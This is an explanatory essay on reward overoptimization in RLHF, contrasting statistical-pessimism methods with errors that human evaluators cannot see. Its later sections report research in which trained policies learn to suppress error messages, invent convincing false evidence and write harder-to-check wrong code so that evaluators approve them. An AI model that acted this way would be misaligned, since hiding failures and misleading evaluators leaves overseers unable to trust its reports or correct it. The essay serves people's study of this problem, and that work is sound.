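# Whether research on statistical pessimism addresses the dangerous part of reward overoptimization

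## Two ways a learned reward can be wrong

Reward overoptimization is a failure in the training of AI systems. Developers can rarely write down what makes a response good, so they train a second model to predict how people would rate it, and then adjust the system to score well on those predictions. The responses improve at first, but past some point they get worse while the score keeps rising. Researchers who work on statistical pessimism attribute this to a lack of data, and they lower the predicted rating wherever the data leave it uncertain. Critics answer that the most dangerous failures come instead from people approving bad work because they cannot see what is wrong with it. The two sides disagree about where the error in a learned reward comes from, which depends on how developers obtain the reward.

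### From comparisons to a policy

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides it into three processes: collecting feedback, modelling the reward and optimizing the policy. The policy is the model in training, seen as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. Developers usually fine-tune the model on examples of good answers before RLHF. The model at that point is the reference policy, and it normally generates the responses that people rate.

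Raters mostly compare answers, since choosing the better of two is much easier than writing an ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models, in which the prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and suggests checking a recent source. The rater prefers the second answer. The next stage receives only the prompt, the two answers and the choice, so nobody downstream can tell from this one comparison whether the rater chose that answer for the correct name, the caveat or the greater length.

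A reward model turns many such choices into a score. It is usually a language model whose output layer developers have replaced with one that produces a single number, r(x, y), for a response y to a prompt x. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952, connects scores with choices:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50 percent probability of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's probability to 73 percent, and a three-point lead raises it to 95 percent. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is equivalent to minimizing the average of −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) over the dataset. Only differences between scores matter (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).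 Adding the same constant to every score changes none of the probabilities, so the model can rank responses but its zero point is arbitrary.

Developers then optimize the policy against the score, in one of two ways. The first is training. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of responses with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

maximize: average r(x, y) − λ × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

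KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy is from the reference policy. It is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the log ratio of each response's probability under the new policy to its probability under the reference policy. The coefficient λ sets its weight.

The second way, best-of-n, leaves the model unchanged. It samples n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. Its distance from the reference policy is also measurable, conventionally as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 for a thousand samples and about 10 for sixty thousand.

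RLHF is now only one part of this stage of development, which Lambert says also includes instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable answers. It is the main method where quality is a matter of human preference.

### The overoptimization curve

Overoptimization means optimizing the learned reward past the point where the true quality of responses stops rising and begins to fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect with a substitute for human raters. A fixed reward model of 6 billion parameters produced the training labels and also served as the standard of true quality, an arrangement known as a gold-reward experiment. They fitted smaller reward models to its labels and optimized against those. The gold score rose, peaked and declined while the learned score went on climbing. With d for the square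 root of the KL divergence, these formulas describe the gold score:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β vary with the size of the reward model and the amount of data it was trained on. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and falls back to the reference policy's score at twice that distance.

More comparisons improve the outcome, though slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The height of the peak rose linearly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Multiplying M by 500, the full range tested, raises √(log M) by only about 40 percent. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4's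 verdicts to measure quality, found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model.

Overoptimization is different from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. Lambert explains that an overoptimized policy has become better at earning the learned reward, on new prompts as well as old ones, but earning more of that reward no longer means doing better at the intended goal.

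Suppose the learned score were the true score plus independent random noise, with both the true score and the noise normally distributed. Selecting for a high learned score would then partly select for noise, but true quality would still rise. If the noise varied as much as true quality does, each extra point of learned reward would bring half a point of true reward on average. Gao and colleagues conclude that a fall in true quality requires a different kind of noise or another mechanism. They expect the main cause to be responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, where the link between learned and true scores weakens.

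### Three rewards, two errors

"True quality" has so far covered two things that can differ: what developers want and what raters approve. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, separate them by distinguishing three rewards. The true reward, R*, is how good a response really is by the standard the developers care about, such as whether a program is correct. The evaluator reward, R_human, is the score that evaluators give under ordinary working conditions, often in a hurry. The learned reward, R_train, is the score that training optimizes, usually the output of a reward model. On a common scale, the total error of the learned reward splits in two:

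R_train − R* = (R_train − R_human) + (R_human − R*)

This is only algebra, and it needs a convention to be useful. Evaluators see a tiny share of the responses a policy could produce. For the rest, R_human always means the score the same evaluators would give if they saw the response, with the same time and tools. Without this convention, the first bracket would be undefined for unrated responses, which are the ones optimization tends to reach. R_human also depends on how the evaluation is done, so it changes if raters get an hour instead of three minutes, or an assistant that points out mistakes.

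Estimation error is the part of the gap between R_train and R_human that more or better-placed judgments from the same evaluators would close. It includes raters' random mistakes, because these average out over many judgments, and errors caused by gaps in the data. For example, if the longer answers in the data were generally better because they contained more information, a reward model fitted to those ratings may score length itself highly. Optimization then produces three pages in reply to a question that needed two lines. Raters would mark such an answer down, but the data included no answers like it.

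Gao and colleagues use the same illustration and report that optimized policies in other experiments did produce very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. Researchers say coverage is poor when the rated data do not represent the responses the policy now produces. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces overoptimization to this mismatch, which arises because developers fit the reward model to responses from the starting policy, then apply it to a policy that moves further from that starting point with every update.

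Evaluator error is the gap between R_human and R*, and collecting more judgments of the same kind does not close it. Suppose a prompt asks for a proof, and the policy returns a fluent, well-organized argument that divides by a quantity that may be zero. Raters with a few minutes each follow the general idea, miss the error and approve. The reward model correctly predicts their approval, and a thousand more ratings from the same people would only make the high score more certain. Casper and colleagues trace the problem to the training target, because a policy trained against a reward model fitted to human approval can exploit the difference between what is good and what people rate as good. Gao and colleagues named this mismatch between labels and human intent as a second source of overoptimization, which their experiment did not capture.

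Some invented scores out of ten show how the errors combine:

| Response | R_train | R_human | R* | Estimation error | Evaluator error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padded three-page answer | 9 | 4 | 4 | +5 | 0 |
| Persuasive wrong proof | 9 | 9 | 2 | 0 | +7 |
| The same wrong proof in an unfamiliar format | 3 | 9 | 2 | −6 | +7 |

In the last row, the reward model scores a proof lower than the raters would have, and that score happens to be close to the proof's true value. New ratings would raise the score and make the learned reward less accurate. Removing estimation error brings R_train closer to R_human, which helps only to the extent that R_human is accurate.

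It is also impossible to tell from a symptom alone which error produced it. Wen and colleagues list verbosity among the traits that lead people to approve flawed answers, and if the raters overvalue length, the padded answer is an evaluator error. The same applies when a language model replaces the human rater, in which case R_human stands for that model's score. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists verbosity as a known bias of such judges. To tell the errors apart, someone has to show the suspect response to the evaluators and compare their verdict with a more reliable one.

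A third source of error arises when the reward model is too simple to fit the evaluators' judgments. Lambert calls this approximation error. It also makes R_train differ from R_human, but more data will not remove it.

### The two positions

Researchers who work on pessimism see overoptimization mainly as estimation error. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) describe a policy that drifts away from the responses covered by the rated data to ones where the reward model is inaccurate. They ask whether the data contain too little information for any algorithm to help, or whether existing algorithms use the data poorly. Earlier theory on learning from fixed datasets suggests to them that the algorithms are at fault and that the remedy is to choose responses by a cautious estimate of reward. Defenders of this approach hold that estimation error causes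 most of the overoptimization seen in practice. They can point out that fresh feedback during training reduces the problem, as one would expect if thin data caused it. Because such feedback is expensive, a method that gets more out of existing ratings is also useful in practice. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling*, for example, got better results than the baseline methods in summarization and chatbot tasks by refitting the reward model to the original comparisons, reweighted to suit the current policy.

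The critics are more worried about evaluator error. Wen and colleagues regard the exploitation of R_train alone as less harmful, because people who recognize a bad output can reject it, but they are likely to accept one that misleads them. Casper and colleagues class the problem as a fundamental limitation of RLHF, meaning that developers could fully overcome it only by using a method that was no longer RLHF. They expect human feedback to be especially poor when the systems under evaluation are more capable than people. On this view, a cautious estimate of what raters would say gives no protection where the raters would be confidently wrong. The critics would work on better labels and on scalable oversight, which includes methods such as debate or AI-written critiques that help evaluators judge work they could not judge well unaided.

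## What statistical pessimism does and what it assumes

The cautious estimate that the two sides disagree about has a precise form and mathematical guarantees. The conditions on those guarantees determine which kind of error they address.

### The cautious score

The procedure has four steps. A learning algorithm estimates the reward of each response, measures how uncertain each estimate is, subtracts a penalty that grows with the uncertainty, and then optimizes what remains. In the simplest setting there is a short list of responses, and raters have compared each one a known number of times. A common form of the cautious score is then

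r̂ − λ/√n

where r̂ is the estimated reward, n is the number of comparisons behind it and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The square root appears because random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. With λ = 1, two responses might score as follows:

| Response | Comparisons | Estimate | Penalty | Cautious score |
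|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| B | 1 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A greedy rule uses only the estimate, so it picks B, but A has the higher cautious score. B may still be the better response, but a single comparison is weak evidence for that. If B kept its estimate of 1.5 over three comparisons, its cautious score would rise to 0.92, which is higher than A's. Even with a single comparison, B would have the higher cautious score if λ were below about 0.56.

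Suppose each penalty is a true margin of error, so that A's reward lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and B's between 0.5 and 2.5. Choosing A guarantees at least 0.9, while choosing B guarantees only 0.5. The pessimistic choice always has the highest lower limit, and no response's true reward exceeds its own lower limit by more than twice its penalty. The pessimistic choice can therefore fall short of any rival by at most twice that rival's penalty. This is 0.2 for a rival measured as well as A but 2 for one like B, so pessimism may pass over an excellent response that raters have hardly seen. The greedy choice's possible loss also depends on the uncertainty of the response it picks, and it tends to pick responses whose estimates are too high.

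Comparison data can produce far larger errors than the table suggests. In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) consider three options with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Raters compare the first with the second 1,000 times and the first with the third only once. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the third option has a 27 percent chance of winning that one comparison. If it does, fitting the reward model to completion gives the third option an infinite lead over the first, because a larger lead always makes the recorded win more probable under the model. A policy optimized against this reward always chooses the third option and gets a true reward of 0. Zhu and colleagues gradually replace the recorded choices with the reward model's own predicted probabilities during training, which leaves rarely compared pairs with little influence. They offer this as an alternative to the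 lower confidence bound, the statistical name for scores that subtract a penalty, such as r̂ − λ/√n.

Counting comparisons does not work for language models. They can produce so many different responses that n is zero for almost all of them, which would make their penalty infinite. Most of the theory instead measures uncertainty by how far a policy has moved from the responses that raters saw.

### Coverage and two kinds of guarantee

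The coverage coefficient of a policy π is

C(π) = average, over π's responses, of π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)

The ratio is a response's probability under π divided by its probability under the reference policy π_ref, which generated the rated responses. If the two policies are identical, C is 1. If π always gives the same response, C is 2 when π_ref gives that response half the time, and 1,000 when π_ref gives it once in a thousand times.

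The coefficient limits how much a reward model's error can grow when the policy changes:

average error under π ≤ √(C(π) × average squared error under π_ref)

This follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a standard bound on the average of a product. Suppose the reward model's typical error on the reference policy's responses is 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a policy with C = 4, the average error is at most 0.2. With C = 100, the bound is 1, which is the full length of the scale, so the reward model's accuracy on its own data no longer guarantees anything.

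Long responses make coverage harder. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025), a survey of the theory of learning from fixed datasets, describes how probability ratios multiply over a sequence of decisions. A language model's response is such a sequence, with one decision for each token (a word or word fragment). If a policy makes each of 100 tokens 10 percent more probable than the reference policy does, the whole response becomes almost 14,000 times more probable.

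Jiang and Xie call all-policy versus single-policy coverage a key distinction in the field. An all-policy guarantee requires enough data to cover every policy that training could produce, including the one with the largest C. Greedy optimization has this kind of guarantee, but it means very little for a language model, because some possible policies concentrate on responses that the reference policy almost never gives. In a single-policy guarantee, the amount of data required depends only on the C of the policy one wants to match. The guarantee holds for all such target policies at once, so the learned policy does nearly as well as the best policy that the data cover.

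Researchers treat the single-policy guarantee as robustness to overoptimization because it limits the harm from errors outside the data. Even if a reward model badly overrates a million unrated responses, the learned policy must still be nearly as good as any policy the data covers well. The reference policy is one of these, with C = 1, so the learned policy cannot end up much worse than the model that training started from. In gold-reward experiments, by contrast, true quality can fall back to that level or below it.

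### Why the usual KL penalty is too weak

Huang and colleagues argue that RLHF's usual KL penalty measures distance from the reference policy on the wrong scale. It averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, while the possible error in the reward depends on the ratio itself. Suppose training raises a response's probability from one in a thousand to one half. The ratio is 500, and its logarithm is about 6. If the response had started at one in a million, the ratio would be 500,000 and the logarithm about 13. The KL penalty would roughly double, although the reference policy would have produced the response, and raters could have seen it, only a thousandth as often.

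Their alternative is the chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratio and equals (C − 1)/2, so penalizing it directly penalizes poor coverage. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and λ = 0.1, the best policy under a KL penalty can make a response up to about 22,000 times as probable as it is under the reference policy, compared with roughly 11 times under the chi-squared penalty.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with one prompt and four possible responses. The table works through the example with 100 comparisons and λ = 0.1. The chance that neither of the two rare responses appears in the data is about 13 percent. In that case, the true reward function and one that swaps the rewards of the rare responses fit the comparisons equally well, so the fitting procedure may return the wrong one.

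| Response | True reward | Fitted reward | Reference probability | With KL penalty | With chi-squared and KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, decent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 40% | 93% |
| Common, bad | 0 | 0 | 49% | under 1% | 4% |
| Rare, good | 1 | 0 | 0.5% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Rare, bad | 0 | 1 | 0.5% | 60% | 3% |
| Average true reward | | | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.47 |

Both trained policies use the same wrong reward. The first, trained with the KL penalty, ends up worse than the reference policy, which is a small example of overoptimization. A stronger KL penalty helps, but the best setting reaches only about 0.42 and also limits the policy's improvement when the fitted reward is right. In a slightly larger version of the example, Huang and colleagues prove that no setting of the KL penalty makes the loss shrink faster than 1/log n, where n is the number of comparisons. With the chi-squared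 penalty, the loss shrinks like 1/√n. At a million comparisons, log n is about 14 and √n is 1,000.

They put the idea into practice by changing one line of direct preference optimization (DPO), one of the methods that train the policy directly on comparisons. DPO uses a property of the KL-penalized objective. For each prompt, the best policy for a reward r satisfies

r = λ log(π/π_ref) + a constant

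The log ratio can therefore replace the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula, and training adjusts the policy until its log ratios predict the raters' choices. Chi-squared preference optimization replaces log z with z + log z, where z is the ratio π/π_ref. Raising a response's reward by λ multiplies its ratio by about 2.7 under DPO but adds less than 1 to it under the new formula, ignoring the rescaling that makes the probabilities sum to one. The formula keeps the logarithm because a pure chi-squared penalty can push probabilities to exactly zero, where the ratio can no longer be substituted for the reward.

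For this method Huang and colleagues prove a single-policy guarantee. With high probability, the learned policy's average true reward falls short of any target policy π* by at most

a constant × √(C(π*) × log|Π| / n)

where |Π| is the number of policies that the model could represent. The bound gives a rate and no usable number, because the constant grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. Reaching this rate also requires a value of λ that depends on C(π*), which nobody knows in advance, and the proof offers no way to find it from the data. A value set without that knowledge still gives a guarantee, but the loss then grows with C instead of its square root.

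### Choosing against the worst plausible reward

Another way to be cautious is to consider every reward function that fits the data reasonably well and to judge a policy by the least favourable one. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, write this as a maximization over policies with a minimization over reward functions inside it:

maximize over π: the minimum over r of [ η × (average r under π − average r under a baseline − λ × KL) + misfit(r) ]

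The misfit is the usual loss for fitting a reward model, and η sets the weight of the caution. The minimization finds a reward function that gives the policy a low score without contradicting the data too much. In the earlier example, a low score for A would conflict with many of its 100 comparisons, and a low score for B with only one. The objective therefore lowers rewards most where comparisons are few, without an explicit count. It includes a baseline because comparisons reveal only differences in reward.

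Liu and colleagues also prove a guarantee for this objective, and it requires coverage only of the target policy. But a minimization nested inside a maximization is hard to run on a language model, so they reverse the order, with the reward function first and the policy responding to it. The problem then reduces to the DPO loss plus an imitation loss, which trains the policy to reproduce good responses, typically the ones raters preferred.

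They use a dataset with a single comparison, in which response a beat response b, to show why imitation helps. A third response, c, is worthless and does not appear in the data. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of b's probability to a's, so it is at its minimum whenever b has probability zero. A policy that splits its responses evenly between a and c therefore minimizes the loss. The imitation term raises the probability of a and leaves none for c.

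The reversal is valid if the set of reward functions is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in the set. Liu and colleagues assume this or a similar property and describe the conditions as mild. Huang and colleagues object to the reversal on the grounds that convexity is unrealistic for language models, because the functions that a neural network of fixed size can represent do not form a convex set.

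The example with four responses shows why the order matters. When the policy is chosen first, the minimization can always select the reward function that makes the policy's most likely rare response worthless, so the decent common response is the best choice. When the reward function is chosen first, the policy can concentrate on whichever rare response that function rates highly. If the two functions were averaged, each rare response would be worth 0.5, the same as the decent one, so the policy would gain nothing by switching to a rare response. But a set that contains only the two functions does not include their average. Huang and colleagues prove that the DPO-plus-imitation method can fail in a version of this example. The imitation term does not help because the right and wrong policies imitate the data equally well.

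This objection means that adding an imitation loss is not enough to transfer the guarantee to a real language model. The guarantee still holds for the original nested objective. The objection also does not show that the practical method fails in ordinary training, since the counterexample relies on a set of two reward functions and an unlucky dataset.

### Pessimism after training

Developers can also apply pessimism when a finished model answers a prompt. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study best-of-n with a fixed, imperfect reward model. If n is now the number of sampled responses and ε² is the reward model's average squared error on the reference policy's responses, the loss against a target policy is at most of the order of

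C(π*)/n + √(n × ε²)

This leaves out constants and logarithms. The first term falls as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include a good response. The second term rises, because a larger sample is more likely to include a response that the reward model badly overrates. In best-of-n, n alone controls both effects. Even the ideal n leaves a loss of the order of (C × ε²)^⅓, whereas the theoretical minimum for any method is of the order of √(C × ε²). If C × ε² is 0.001, these come to about 0.1 and 0.03.

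Inference-time pessimism gives each sampled response a weight of (r̂ − t)/λ, or zero if its score r̂ is below the threshold t. The algorithm sets t so that the weights average to 1. It then goes through the responses in turn, accepts each with probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. This approximates the policy that chi-squared regularization would produce, without further training.

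Suppose 999 of a thousand sampled responses score 0.6 and one scores 1.0, perhaps by mistake. Best-of-n always returns the outlier. With λ = 0.2, the threshold is about 0.4, so the ordinary responses have weights of about 1 and the outlier has a weight of about 3. The algorithm returns the outlier about 0.3 percent of the time. Sampling more responses would barely change this, because the highest possible weight depends on λ and hardly on n. Huang and colleagues prove that the method's guarantee does not worsen as n increases and that, with the right λ, it matches the theoretical minimum up to a constant factor.

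Best-of-n is sometimes nearly as good. Huang and colleagues prove that a well-chosen n comes close to the minimum when no response is much more probable under the target policy than under the reference policy. They expect this condition to hold for tasks whose answers are either right or wrong, provided the reference policy is right reasonably often.

### What the guarantees assume

The guarantees for both training methods assume that raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with the true reward, R*, as the reward in that formula. They also assume realizability, which means that the set of reward functions, or the equivalent set of policies, includes the correct one.

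The first assumption sets R_human equal to R*, so there is no evaluator error, only random variation in individual choices. Realizability means the model can represent the correct answer if it has enough data, which removes approximation error and leaves only estimation error. Huang and colleagues say that they focus on the "statistical problems" behind overoptimization, and that the choice of objective and the difficulty of optimizing it also affect how far quality falls.

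If raters instead choose according to an R_human that differs from R*, the same proofs apply with R_human in place of R*. The learned policy then does nearly as well as any well-covered policy when measured by R_human, but the theorems don't establish how good a measure R_human is.

The Bradley-Terry assumption is also substantial, because it gives every response a single score and so cannot describe preferences that run in a circle, with a beating b, b beating c and c beating a. Such circles can arise when a dataset combines the majority choices of people with different tastes. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have a single-policy guarantee for general preferences, even when the true preference model is known to be one of two candidates. They obtain a weaker guarantee, which also requires the data to cover a strong reply to any policy that might compete with the learned one.

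The theorem for inference-time pessimism takes the reward model as given and measures ε² against the true reward, R*. It does not assume that the labels come from R*, so ε² includes evaluator error as well as estimation error. The guarantee still holds when raters are mistaken, but it becomes weaker, and more ratings of the same kind cannot restore it. If a reward model predicts raters' scores perfectly, but those scores are typically wrong by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the bound on the loss for a target policy with C = 4 is of the order of 0.6.

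## Errors that evaluators cannot see

When raters are mistaken, the guarantees behind pessimism hold for R_human, not for R*. How much harm this does depends on why the raters are mistaken. Developers can remove some causes by paying evaluators more or giving them more time, but others would remain however much developers spent.

### Four causes of evaluator error

Casper and colleagues describe four causes: carelessness, missing information, lack of skill, and being misled. They call carelessness and missing information tractable because developers could deal with them by running RLHF better. They count lack of skill and being misled among RLHF's fundamental limitations.

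More time and better pay reduce carelessness the most. Evaluators get tired or lose interest, and because developers often pay them per example, they earn more by rushing. Some hand the work to a chatbot. Better working conditions and quality checks reduce these mistakes but never eliminate them. Mistakes that evaluators make independently count as estimation error, so carelessness becomes evaluator error only when evaluators take the same shortcuts. For example, Casper and colleagues note that people who must pick text that satisfies certain constraints can come to prefer evasive answers with little content.

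Even careful, expert and well-paid evaluators can make errors when they are not shown what matters. Casper and colleagues recount an experiment in which people judged a simulated robotic hand from two-dimensional images. The hand was supposed to grasp an object, but the policy learned to move it between the object and the evaluators' viewpoint, which looked the same on the screen. To tell the difference, the evaluators needed a second camera angle rather than more time with the same images. Casper and colleagues consider the problem tractable because developers can give evaluators everything the policy observes, though they warn that presenting it comprehensibly may be hard. For example, an evaluator with five minutes to review a ten-thousand-line log could not read most of it.

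Evaluators can miss errors because they lack skill, even when they have the information and time they need. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which evaluators with no time limit missed over half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries. Higher pay helps with this problem only if it attracts more skilled evaluators, and it stops helping once a policy is better at the task than any available expert.

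Of the four causes of evaluator error, only being misled depends on what the policy has learned. An evaluator may catch nearly all the mistakes in ordinary answers but miss the same mistakes once training has made the policy more convincing. An error rate measured before training can therefore underestimate the rate after training. Extra time helps if evaluators use it to check claims for themselves. But Casper and colleagues do not expect human fallibility to disappear, especially when a policy is under pressure to exploit it.

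"Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" describes the line between tractable and fundamental problems as soft, and the causes of evaluator error do overlap. A rushed evaluator lacks information that a patient one would have found, and persuasion works best on people who cannot check. Even when a problem is tractable, developers have to notice that evaluators are missing something before they can fix it.

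### Judging from what can be seen

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, built a mathematical model of missing information. A policy produces a sequence of events, such as commands and their results. Evaluators see only observations of those events, such as a log. They form a belief about what happened, with a probability for each sequence that could have produced the log, and they judge the log by its expected value:

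apparent value of a log = sum over possible sequences of (believed probability × true value)

These evaluators want exactly what the developers want, and they choose between logs according to the Bradley-Terry formula. Their only limitation is that they cannot see everything. Lang and colleagues show that with unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF learns the apparent value up to a constant and then selects the policy with the highest average apparent value. The learned reward matches R_human perfectly, so there is no estimation error, and all the remaining harm comes from evaluator error.

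In one example, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package that needs them. Installing the drivers earns 1 point and installing CUDA earns another 10, while a failed attempt at CUDA subtracts 5. The agent can run the CUDA installation with error messages switched off. If the installation then fails, the user is left uninformed, which subtracts 1 more point.

Suppose the log shows that the drivers were installed and contains nothing about CUDA. Either the agent stopped after the drivers, which is worth 1, or it tried to install CUDA, failed and suppressed the error, which is worth 1 − 5 − 1 = −5. Evaluators who consider these equally likely give the log a score of −2, but they would give a visible failure −4. Suppressing the error therefore raises the score of a failed installation by 2 points, although it makes the true outcome 1 point worse.

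The table gives average values for two cases with these rewards. In case A, CUDA installs successfully half the time, and evaluators who see no mention of it put the probability of a hidden failure at 50 percent. In case B, it installs successfully only 10 percent of the time, and the evaluators put that probability at 90 percent.

| Policy | A: true value | A: apparent value | B: true value | B: apparent value |
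|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install drivers, then stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In case A, the best policy tries to install CUDA and shows any errors, but RLHF selects the policy that hides them. RLHF would keep selecting that policy until evaluators believed there was more than a five-sixths chance of a hidden failure whenever the log showed no output.

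Case B shows that evaluators' suspicion can also do harm. CUDA will probably fail to install, so the agent should stop after the drivers. But stopping leaves a silent log, which these evaluators read as a likely cover-up. RLHF therefore selects the policy that attempts the installation in full view, because a visible failure looks better to them than silence. This policy loses 3.5 points of true reward.

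Lang and colleagues define a failure of each kind. A policy's overestimation error is the average amount by which its apparent value exceeds its true value, counting zero wherever it does not. Its underestimation error is the same measure in the other direction. They then compare the policy with a truly optimal one:

- Deceptive inflation means that the policy has a higher overestimation error and a higher apparent value.
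- Overjustification means that the policy has a lower underestimation error and a lower true value.

Hiding errors in case A is deceptive inflation, since it raises the overestimation error from 0 to 1.5 and the apparent value from 3.5 to 4.5. The pointless installation in case B is overjustification, since it lowers the underestimation error from 5.4 to 0 but also lowers the true value from 1 to −2.5. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work, which keeps the adviser well informed but leaves no time to plan. "Deceptive" here means that the policy's behaviour gives evaluators a false belief, whether or not the policy intends it.

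Their theorem covers settings in which the same events always produce the same observations. Take a policy that is optimal by apparent value but not by true value, and another that is optimal by true value but not by apparent value. Relative to the second policy, the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof is short. For every policy,

apparent value − true value = overestimation error − underestimation error

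The policy that RLHF selects has the higher apparent value and the lower true value, so its apparent value minus its true value is larger. This difference equals overestimation error minus underestimation error, so the selected policy must have a higher overestimation error or a lower underestimation error. A higher overestimation error together with the higher apparent value is deceptive inflation, and a lower underestimation error together with the lower true value is overjustification. The theorem classifies the possible failures but does not estimate how common or harmful they are.

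More comparisons cannot help, because the result already assumes unlimited comparisons. Lang and colleagues also gave the learning algorithm a perfect account of what the evaluators believed. It then found the best policy in three of four simulated cases, but in case A it still chose to hide errors. In that case, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not error messages were on, so the comparisons reveal only an average of the rewards for the two kinds of success. A reward function that strongly favours success with errors suppressed fits the evaluators' choices as well as the true one does. The same ambiguity exists in case B, where Lang and colleagues attribute the good result to luck.

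The discrepancy would disappear if evaluators knew exactly which policy they were judging and reasoned perfectly about it. In case A, they would know that the policy always attempts CUDA, so they would infer failure from a silent log and score it at −5. Hiding errors would then look no better than it is. Real evaluators lack this knowledge, and training keeps changing the policy.

Lang and colleagues assume that evaluators compute expected values over every possible history. They accept that people don't do this, but they consider the assumption optimistic and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad. Their examples have only a few states and use simulated evaluators. The examples show that an incentive to look good can exist even when the learning has no flaws, but they don't show how strongly language models respond to that incentive when people judge them.

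### An experiment with human evaluators

Wen and colleagues studied that question using two tasks with known right answers. QuALITY consists of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens. The policy had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. APPS consists of programming problems, and a program counted as correct if it passed every test supplied with the problem, 34 on average.

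They trained two language models of 7 billion parameters, one for each task. For QuALITY, they ran the training twice, once with a task-specific reward model that imitated people's verdicts on arguments about such passages, and once with a general one based on users' votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. APPS had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. In a pilot study, evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests, so the reward was whether a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

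People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. The 35 QuALITY evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had the passage and three minutes per answer. The 10 APPS evaluators were students with Python experience who had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Each group judged answers to 250 questions and earned more for correct verdicts.

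Approval rose in every setting, while correctness barely changed. The error rate in the table is the share of all verdicts that were wrong. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved, measured on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Training reward | Rise in approval | Error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
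| QuALITY, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

False positives rose by 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 percentage points on APPS. Evaluators judging the policy trained on the task-specific reward did worse than chance.

Wen and colleagues found that training had made the wrong answers harder to catch. Laziness does not explain the change, since QuALITY evaluators used their full three minutes both before and after training, and APPS evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote more varied tests. The original QuALITY model often invented irrelevant evidence or argued for both options, while the trained one invented more convincing evidence and argued for only one. Wrong programs became more tangled, with fewer separate functions,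 so evaluators relied on tests instead of reading the code. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full set.

Missing information and persuasion both seem to contribute to the effect. A 5,000-token passage takes about fifteen minutes to read, and evaluators had three minutes, so they could check only parts of an argument. The experiment did not include evaluators with more time or expertise, so it cannot show how much either would reduce the effect.

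### What the critique found

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll planned to build on this experiment but found problems in its code. They describe the problems in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), published in the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR.

The most serious problems affect QuALITY. During training, the code cut each passage to a few hundred tokens before giving it to the policy. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages still contained enough to settle the question, and in 86 to 88 percent of cases it judged that they did not. The reward models received only the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, without any of the passage. The policy therefore usually could not find out which answer was right, and the reward model, which could not recognize the right answer, had little to reward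 except a plausible argument. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the policy learned to give the same letter about 98 percent of the time, whatever the question.

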